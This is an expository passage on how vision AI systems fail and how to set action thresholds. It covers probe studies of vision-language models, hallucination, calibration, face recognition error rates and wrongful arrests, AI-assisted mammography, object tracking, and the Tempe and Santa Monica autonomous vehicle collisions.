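When a model answers wrongly, either the information never reached its last layer or the model didn't use it. Theodoridis and colleagues call the first a perceptual failure and the second a cognitive failure, and distinguish them by comparing each model's answers with those of their linear probes. The table gives some of their results, as percentages, for objects 5 metres away. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

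| Question | Model | Model's answers right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which blinker is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | Ovis2.5 | 49 | 84 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50 | 65 |

InternVL3.5 is the clearest case of a model that contains the relevant information but doesn't use it. Errors about the pedestrian's direction look more like failures of perception, since even the probe did only somewhat better than chance. Training on driving scenes doesn't necessarily help. DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving, also scored 50 percent on the blinkers, while its probe scored 89 percent.

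One likely reason a model leaves information unused is that it splits probability among several versions of the same answer. Suppose a picture shows two barrels, and a model gives "two" 30 percent, the fragment "tw" 25 percent and "three" 35 percent. The two forms of the right answer total 55 percent, but the model outputs "three". Theodoridis and colleagues found this pattern in some cases, and others remain unexplained.

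A probe can mislead because it may find a pattern that the model doesn't use. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's internal numbers along the direction a probe has found and checking whether the output changes to match. When Theodoridis and colleagues steered the direction for a pedestrian's presence, the pedestrian disappeared from the description in nearly every trial, and the rest of the description stayed accurate. With DriveFusionQA, steering the number of pedestrians worked in only 3 of 38 trials, although probes could detect that number in the model.

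Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, checked models' written answers for signs that evidence had gone unused. They asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photos that showed several cars. They counted an answer as right if it listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant. The models gave a single answer 96 to 100 percent of the time.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because a person might also answer for the most prominent car. It is more telling that four of the five models still gave a single answer 49 to 85 percent of the time when Dai and colleagues told them to list the visible candidates first. The abstract gives a figure of over 95 percent for models that had listed the candidates, but in the results that figure is for models that hadn't been told to list anything.

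Marking the objects barely helped those four models. When Dai and colleagues also told them to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted and then decide, the share of single answers fell to between 8.5 and 12 percent. The models still answered at least 99 percent of the questions correctly when only one object fitted. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, listing the candidates was enough to reduce the share of single answers to 10 percent.

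Instructions help less when a model has to know what to look for. In another part of the study, models had to say what stage an activity had reached, such as whether a tool had touched an object yet. On physical changes like this, three models averaged 29 percent. The average rose to 86 percent when Dai and colleagues told the models which change of stage to check. It was 27 percent when the researchers named the wrong change and 48 percent when the models had to choose for themselves. A robot that has to decide whether its gripper has closed on a bottle would benefit from a specific check for that, which its designers can specify in advance.

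### Invented and mixed-up objects

Hallucination should become more common as an image gets worse, because the model has less information. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), Cheng and Li tested this with photos of city streets. They blurred, darkened or partly covered each photo in three steps, the last of which hid a quarter of the picture. They then measured how many of the kinds of object named by a model were not in the scene, and how often the model left out a kind that matters for safety, such as pedestrians or traffic signs.

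The paper's abstract describes severe failures as the image degrades, but the numbers are less dramatic. The share of invented objects in the output of one model, Qwen2-VL, rose from 12 percent on clear images to 15 percent on the darkest and 17 percent on the most blurred. The model left out something important in 72 percent of the clear images and 70 percent of the darkest. CLIP, which ranks a list of objects instead of writing sentences, had an omission rate of 94 percent on both.

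Qwen2-VL's results did not change in the dark, although a standard segmentation network's score fell from 77 to 26 on the same darkened images, so they were clearly harder to read. Qwen2-VL may cope well with darkness, or it may be describing what city streets usually contain. Darkened photos of empty streets could help to decide between these explanations, because if the model reported pedestrians there too, it would be guessing.

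Cheng and Li also asked whether it was safe to drive on. Qwen2-VL gave a usable yes or no for only 4 percent of the clear images, and Cheng and Li counted unclear answers as wrong. Its 100 percent error rate on that question is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges danger.

Some invented objects combine features of real ones. For example, a model may report a purple heart in a picture that contains only a purple star and a blue heart. Psychologists call the problem of keeping each feature attached to the right object the binding problem. If a model represented a scene only by adding up its features, a purple star and a blue heart would give the same sum as a purple heart and a blue star. Real models do better because they also keep some information about position.

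In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such objects overlap inside three models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3). For each of 36 combinations of color and shape, they averaged the models' internal numbers over many pictures of a single object to get a vector, or direction. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Objects that shared a color or a shape had more similar directions than objects that shared neither.

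The researchers then showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a particular shape was there. Accuracy fell as the shape most like the target became more similar to it. When the target was present, similar shapes led to misses, and the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97. When it was absent, they led to false alarms, and the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.88.

The correlations probably make the link look stronger than it is. Savietto and colleagues grouped the trials by similarity and compared the groups' accuracy, which hides the variation between individual trials. A crowded picture is also more likely to contain a close match, so crowding itself may explain part of the effect.

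The steering tests give better evidence that the models use these directions. Replacing the direction for one color with the direction for another made the models report the new color in 85 to 96 percent of trials with real photos. Directions from ordinary probes worked in only 3.7 percent of trials for Qwen and Gemma, which confirms that a probe can separate two groups of images by a pattern the model hardly uses.

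### Newer models on tests that earlier ones failed

Many published failures come from models that newer ones have overtaken. BabyVision is a set of puzzles based on visual skills that people develop in early childhood. Wizwand's *Multimodal Reasoning on BabyVision (test)* lists scores of 34.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and 49.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed 68.5 percent for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. On one group of questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), scores rose from 35.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

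The current generation has improved further. The data company Surge AI tests models on specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 45 percent, GPT-6 Astra 71 and Gemini 4 Argon 71.6. Gemini 4 Argon also scored highest of 65 models, with 87.5 percent overall, in an October 2026 test by Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools. But progress is uneven across tasks. Roboflow gives the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.8 percent for identifying objects but 52.7 percent for counting them.

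Tasks that require repeated looking were still very hard for AI models in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items covering 17 kinds of task, such as counting connected shapes and moving step by step through a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Without the images, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4 percent, so guessing helps little. The test is small and predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which may do much better.

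### People make mistakes too

Some critics take binding errors and hallucinations as proof that models don't understand images. The usual reply is that people make the same kinds of mistake, and nobody takes this as proof that people can't understand pictures. In the psychologist Anne Treisman's experiments, people who saw colored shapes only briefly, while attending to something else, sometimes reported one shape's color as belonging to another. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

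People also fail to use information that is in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) hid a picture of a gorilla in lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

The reply answers the claim that a single strange error proves a total lack of understanding, but it is weaker against the tests above because the conditions differ. Treisman's subjects had only a fraction of a second to look, and their attention was divided. When people have more time, they can check objects one by one, as the human scores on *An Exam for Active Observers* suggest. The models failed on that exam even at their highest effort settings and with the whole picture available.

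Mirages have no close parallel in ordinary vision, because people generally notice when they haven't been shown a picture. The nearest human case may be Anton syndrome. Patients with this condition are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see, and they describe surroundings that aren't there.

Comparing a machine that acts with people matters most when the comparison suggests a remedy. A driver who isn't sure whether the red light ahead is a traffic signal or a shop sign can slow down and look again. A model that processes each image once can look again only if engineers build in that step, for example by enlarging that part of the image and asking the model about it separately. The car also has to start this second check early enough to get the answer before it must act.

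## Choosing when an output should trigger an action

Even after a second analysis of an unclear shape, a car's vision system may still be unable to determine whether it is an obstacle by the time the car would have to brake. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how probable an obstacle must be before the car brakes, based on how much harm could come from braking unnecessarily and from failing to brake for a real obstacle.

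### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is there, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. A system that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_F on average. Doing nothing costs p × C_M on average. Acting is cheaper when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent, so the system should often act even when the object probably isn't there. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the standard reference for this rule, also shows how to avoid economically incoherent costs. C_M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. An easy mistake is to also count harm that would have happened anyway.

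In emergency braking, if one unneeded hard stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision that costs $100,000, an unneeded stop costs $1,000 on average. Hitting a stopped car might cost $200,000, but if the driver would brake in time nine times out of ten, automatic braking prevents only $20,000 of harm on average. The system should therefore brake when the probability of a stopped car ahead exceeds 1,000/21,000, or about 5 percent. A driverless car has no driver to brake instead, so the threshold drops to 1,000/201,000, or about 0.5 percent.

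At a threshold of 5 percent, the car may make 20 unneeded stops for each real obstacle. Drivers might switch such a system off, which the $1,000 doesn't account for. This may be one reason Ford required its highest confidence level before the car in Philadelphia would brake. The rule also assumes that the car decides once, between braking hard and doing nothing, but a car with distance to spare can slow down gently and wait for the next image.

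Suppose a school camera may have picked up a gun, and the action is to call armed police. A false alarm sends officers with drawn weapons towards someone holding an umbrella. This example counts that harm as 1. If a school shooting is 50 times as bad, one in 100 guns brought to school leads to a shooting, and an early alert prevents half the harm, the expected harm from a miss is 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25. The threshold for calling the police is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. For someone who considers a shooting 1,000 times as bad, the expected harm from a miss is 5 and the threshold is 17 percent.

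These numbers are invented and people will dispute them, but both thresholds are well above the one for braking, because every unneeded armed confrontation does damage and most unneeded stops don't. Asking a member of staff to look at the image takes only a minute, so that action can have a much lower threshold, even with the same detector.

### The trade-off curve

Lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured this trade-off for the face-search software in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 police custody images for the faces of 401 volunteers. In 3,513 searches, the collection contained a photo of the volunteer, and a miss means the software didn't return it. In another 3,914, it contained no photo of the volunteer, and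 a false alarm means the software returned a photo of someone else.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Researchers usually draw such results as an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) plot, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical axis. Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve. Reducing false alarms and misses at the same time requires a better detector or better images.

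The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of all searches are for someone in the collection and both mistakes are equally harmful, 0.85 is the best of the five settings. The best is 0.80 if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.90 if a false alarm is 50 times as harmful as a miss. The base rate also affects the best setting, but only in combination with the harm from each mistake, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain. If the odds that a person is in the collection fall to a tenth of what they were, the best setting changes just as it would if each miss became a tenth as harmful.

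Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold for a match in 2024 after a review found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

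The drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92 percent of the correct matches. Either the images police search with are much worse than the test photos, or many of the lost leads were wrong.

### When 90 percent doesn't mean 90 percent

The cost rule requires a real probability, and many scores aren't probabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores can't be understood as probabilities. Some developers use scores from 0 to 1, and others use scores from 300 to 10,000.

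A classifier's scores also need checking, even though they look more like probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Testers measure this by grouping outputs by confidence score and comparing each group's average score with the share that was right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual summary, expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size.

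Suppose half of a system's 1,000 outputs have an average score of 95 percent, but only 88 percent of them are right. Another 300 average 80 percent and are right 70 percent of the time, and the last 200 average 60 percent and are right 58 percent of the time. The average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.9 percentage points. This average can hide a large gap in a small group, so a team should look most closely at the scores around its threshold. Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 1 percent of images contain a gun, a detector that gives every image a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which images contain one.

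Training encourages overconfidence. Raising the probability of a right answer from 90 to 99 percent cuts the training penalty from 0.15 to 0.01 bits, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its penalty by becoming more certain. It is often just as certain on new images, where it makes mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer errors, and that network size and training methods strongly affected calibration. The networks it tested are now old, and calibration varies between models, so developers have to measure it for their own.

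The same paper recommends a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on images they kept out of training. In the earlier example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave "car" a probability of 84 percent. With T = 2, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 63 percent. The scores stay in the same order, so "car" is still the top answer and the network's accuracy doesn't change.

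A single T can't suit every image. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that it lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, and may still leave some wrong answers too confident. The correction may also fail on images unlike those used to choose T (see the section on unfamiliar conditions).

For a detector that outputs a single probability, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 90 percent, or 9:1, becomes 3:1, which is 75 percent. A score of 1 percent becomes about 9 percent. If a detector needs this correction and doesn't get it, its overconfidence causes misses when the threshold is low and false alarms when it is high. A car with a 5 percent threshold will drive on towards objects that it scores at 1 percent, although about 9 percent of them are real. A gun detector with an 80 percent threshold will call the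 police at a score of 90 percent, although the probability of a gun is only 75 percent.

### One gun a year

Baltimore County's public schools use software called Omnilert to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns, according to The Banner, a Maryland news site. The software alerts principals, safety assistants and central security staff. One false alarm, at Kenwood High School, ended with police pointing guns at a student. The section on handing decisions to a person covers this case.

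To see how hard the task is, suppose a gun detector on the same number of cameras judges each camera's image once a minute for ten hours a day, making 4.2 million judgements a day. If it raises a false alarm on one in every million images without a gun, it will raise about four a day, or 756 in a 180-day school year. If a real gun appears in one of the judged images each year and the detector always catches it, only one alarm in 757, or 0.13 percent, will be real.

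An alarm is strong evidence of a gun, because it is a million times as likely when a gun is present as when one isn't. But guns are so rare that an alarm is still almost certainly false.

Even the 17 percent threshold for calling armed police allows only five false alarms for each real gun. To meet it without human review, the detector could make no more than one mistake in 151 million judgements. For the 80 percent threshold, the limit is one in 3 billion.

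The detector would still produce too many false alarms under different assumptions. With ten guns a year, about one alarm in 77 would be real. Checking an image from every camera once a second would catch guns that appear briefly, but at the same error rate it would produce 252 false alarms a day. Many would be repeats, since an umbrella that looks like a gun in one image will probably look like one in the next.

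Supporters can fairly reply that four alarms a day are few enough for a person to check. If a reviewer dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and never dismisses a real gun, about eight false alarms a year still reach police, and 12 percent of the alarms police receive are real. That share is much higher than without review, though still below 17 percent, and it depends on reviewers not trusting the software too much.

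### Searching ten million faces

A police face search compares one photo with every photo in a collection, called a gallery. If each comparison with a stranger has a one in a million chance of a false match, a gallery of ten million yields about ten wrong candidates. About one candidate in 11 is right if the gallery contains the culprit's photo and the software finds it, and none is right otherwise.

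NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability of at least one false match as

1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of photos. With these numbers, a false match is practically certain. Keeping it to 1 percent of searches would take a rate of about one in a billion. The formula fits most search algorithms, but a significant minority adjust their scores so that a larger gallery doesn't produce more false alarms.

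The software picks candidates because they resemble the suspect, so checking them by eye helps less than one might expect. For the same reason, a witness who then picks out the top candidate adds little independent evidence.

The best software has improved greatly. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that it ranked first in NIST's latest searches of police photos, in a gallery of 12 million people. The Home Office has chosen the company's software for its new face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested that software on the same volunteers as before and found a range of thresholds with no misses and no false alarms (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025).

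However, most of the test photos were good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), NIST's Patrick Grother said that, apart from exceptions such as twins, a search will always succeed if it uses a leading algorithm, the gallery has a recent enough photo of the person, and the image has no serious quality problems. He also showed that comparing images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for strangers. A blurry security image can therefore lead police to the wrong person as well as cause them to miss the right one.

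Live facial recognition systems compare passers-by with photos on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a hit rate of 89 percent. It estimates one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000 photos, and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800. If 50,000 people walk past and five of them are on the longer list, police can expect about nine false alerts and four or five correct ones. Shortening the list improves that ratio only if the people left on it are more likely to walk past than those removed. The false-alert rates are uncertain because the laboratory scaled them down from a test with a larger list, in which only three volunteers set off a false alert.

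### Unequal errors and wrongful arrests

The overall rates combine groups with very different error rates. In the laboratory's test of the software in the Police National Database, a threshold of 0.80 produced false alarms in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women, 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for white women. At 0.90 there were no false alarms, but the software missed 13 percent of Black volunteers, 9 percent of white volunteers and 2 percent of Asian volunteers. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of a match for some people than for others, and a single threshold doesn't account for this. The database uses version 5.5 of the software, although 5.9 is available, and the maker says later versions have much less bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

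NIST's guide describes an algorithm with about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. In another of the guide's examples, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable. Better photography alone won't remove them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches differ between groups even in excellent photos, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups.

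Some US police have treated a face match as if it settled a suspect's identity. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. A man named Dillon told police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, that he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. They rejected his alibi mainly because of a face match, and the authorities later cleared him. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

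In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio says in his complaint that the department's own policy treated face recognition matches only as leads.

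These cases show what can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many searches were made in total. By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though it isn't known how many people they had questioned after a false match.

### Choosing how many people read a mammogram

Breast screening in Sweden is a better example of how to use an uncertain score. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first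 Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

Both kinds of mistake have limited consequences in this design. If the software gives a healthy woman a 10, a second radiologist spends a little time on her images. If it gives a woman with cancer a 5, one radiologist still reads her images and may find the tumour.

In breast cancer screening, the AI procedure found 29 percent more cancers than standard reading and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). False alarms didn't increase. According to epocrates, 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups got a correct all-clear, and standard reading found 73.8 percent of cancers.

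By these figures, standard reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women and raised about 15 false alarms, so a quarter of its alarms were real. With AI, about 30 percent were real. For the hypothetical gun detector, only 0.13 percent were, largely because guns are much rarer in school images than breast cancer is among screened women.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The AI group's rate was 12 percent lower, but the difference was only about 11 cases among 53,000 women, which chance could easily produce. The result supports the trial's conclusion that the AI procedure was no worse on this measure, but doesn't prove that the procedure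 was better.

The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the number of readers. Finding an extra cancer also doesn't necessarily improve a woman's life. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help show how many there were of each kind.

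## Following objects over time and predicting what they will do

People and cars have moved by the time a vehicle responds to an image of them. The vehicle's vision system has to infer speed, intention and hidden objects from a series of images, because a single image doesn't show them. For example, a photo of a woman at the kerb with one foot forward doesn't show whether she is walking or waiting. It also doesn't show the boy who was next to her a second ago and is now behind a van.

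Two images in quick succession aren't enough to measure an object's speed accurately. If each measured position is typically off by 20 centimetres, the change between two positions is off by about 28 centimetres. Over a tenth of a second, that makes the speed wrong by about 2.8 metres per second, twice a normal walking pace, but over a full second the error falls to about 0.28 metres per second. The system therefore needs to keep a history for each object and work out which detections belong to it.

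### Predict, match, update

A tracker keeps a list of objects with an estimated position, speed and uncertainty for each. When a new image arrives, the tracker first predicts where each object should be. If a car was 19 metres ahead and pulling away at 10 metres per second, it should be 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. The prediction is less certain than the old estimate, because the car may have braked since.

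The tracker then matches the new detections to the predicted positions. It rules out pairs that are too far apart and usually chooses the combination with the smallest total error. Suppose it predicts two people at 0 and 1 metre along a pavement, and the detector finds people at 0.9 and 1.9 metres. The closest pair is the second person and the detection at 0.9 metres, but that match puts the first person 1.9 metres from the predicted position, and the squared errors add up to 3.62. Matching each person to the detection 0.9 metres further along gives a total of 1.62, so that is the better match. Many trackers also compare appearance, such as the color of a coat.

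Finally, the tracker updates each estimate, often with a method called a Kalman filter. The filter takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, and the weight of the measurement is

K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the predicted position is 20 metres with a variance of 4, and the measured position is 22 metres with a variance of 1. Then K is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 20 + 0.8 × (22 − 20) = 21.6 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than both the prediction's and the measurement's.

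If the next prediction step raises the variance P by 0.2 to 1.0, the next measurement gets a weight of only 0.5. A full filter also corrects its speed estimate, since a car that is further away than expected has probably been moving faster than expected.

Designers have to choose realistic variances. If they set P to 0.01 in the same example, the estimate moves only 2 centimetres towards the measurement. When a car ahead brakes hard, a filter with such a low P will place it too far away in many successive images.

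### How tracks go wrong

When one person walks past another, the tracker can swap their identities. If the first was walking towards the road and the second was standing still, the tracker now records the walker as having stood still. A test that scores each image separately won't reveal the mistake, because both people still have a correct box.

A tracker can also lose an object when the detector misses it several times in a row. Once the detector finds the object again, the tracker starts a new track with no known speed. The opposite error is a phantom object, which begins with a false alarm such as a reflection on a wet road. The prediction step can then keep the phantom on the list of tracked objects, and even predict that it is moving, after the reflection has gone.

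To avoid reporting objects that aren't there, many trackers confirm an object only after several detections. If a false alarm appears at a given place in one image out of 100, and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. At ten images a second, requiring three in a row delays confirmation by 0.2 seconds for an object that the detector finds every time. But if the detector finds a distant pedestrian in only half of the images, three detections in a row take 14 images on average. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 40 metres in that time. Accepting any three detections out of five is faster but confirms more false objects.

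The tracker also has to keep a record of objects that pass out of view. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second behind a 4.5-metre van is hidden for about 3 seconds. If the tracker deletes objects after half a second without a detection, it will delete the person long before they reappear.

End-to-end systems can lose track of hidden road users in the same way. *BeyondSight* (Papais and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which an earlier end-to-end model, SparseDrive, dropped a road user that another vehicle had completely hidden, then planned a path that crossed the one the road user went on to take. The paper's own model kept an estimate of where the road user might be and left more room. Papais and colleagues chose that case as an illustration, but they also tested their model on 600 samples with hidden, moving road users near the planned path. They concluded that keeping track of hidden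 road users helps most when those road users still matter to the plan.

While the system remembers a hidden person, it should gradually widen the area where they might be and lower the probability that they are still there, because after 3 seconds they may have turned around or got into the van. Otherwise the car could wait indefinitely for someone who has left.

### From tracks to expected paths

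The simplest prediction extends a track in a straight line at its current speed. This works well for a fraction of a second, but errors in speed grow with time. If the errors in position and speed are independent, the typical error after t seconds is

√(σₚ² + t²σᵥ²)

where σₚ is the typical error in position and σᵥ the typical error in speed. With 0.3 metres and 0.4 metres per second, the result is 0.5 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after three. Errors in direction also matter. If a tracker has the heading of a car at 15 metres per second wrong by 2 degrees, the predicted position is 1.6 metres too far to one side after three seconds, which can put the car in the wrong lane.

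Extending a pedestrian's current motion in a straight line gives the wrong prediction when the person changes their mind. The simulated pedestrians in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) include some who hesitate, some who start slowly and then rush as the car approaches, and some who step into the lane and turn back.

Most modern predictors therefore output several possible paths, each with a probability. They use the object's track and class, the lane layout and what other road users are doing. Averaging the paths would be a mistake. If a woman at the kerb will either stay there or be 2.8 metres into the road in two seconds, the average puts her 1.4 metres into the road, where she won't be in either case. The planner should instead weigh the disadvantages of slowing down against the harm if she crosses, as in the threshold rule. Changes to a prediction method need testing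 as thoroughly as changes to a detector. One such change led to a recall, which is covered in the section on incidents.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of wrong predictions

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was traveling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

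Uber's software gave each class of object a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

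| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
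| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

If the software treats a person walking at 1.4 metres per second as stationary, its prediction of their position is off by 2.8 metres after two seconds. The lanes in Tempe were 4.1 metres wide, so a person expected to stay in the middle of the next lane could by then be in the car's own lane.

The software also predicted her path wrongly when it had some of her history to use. At 3.9 seconds, her class had stayed the same for 0.3 seconds, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle would. A stable but wrong class could therefore also have led to a wrong path.

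When the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, moderate braking of 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time, but it kept its speed until it began to slow slightly for a planned turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. That would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary stops. The system did not alert the human operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system still couldn't prevent the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber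 hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The car was about 22 metres away when that second began. Constant braking at 7 metres per second squared from there would have lowered the impact speed to about 18 mph. The software would have braked less than that even without the one-second pause, because it also limited how quickly braking could build up and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force.

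The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she had looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

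After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second pause. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result doesn't show what keeping the earlier positions would have achieved on its own.

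Volvo's simulations suggest that much later braking could also have saved her. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down helped partly because it gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

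### Santa Monica: a fast reaction near a school

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving north past a queue of five cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which reports preliminary findings from March, gives the car's speed before braking as 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The findings do not establish the cause.

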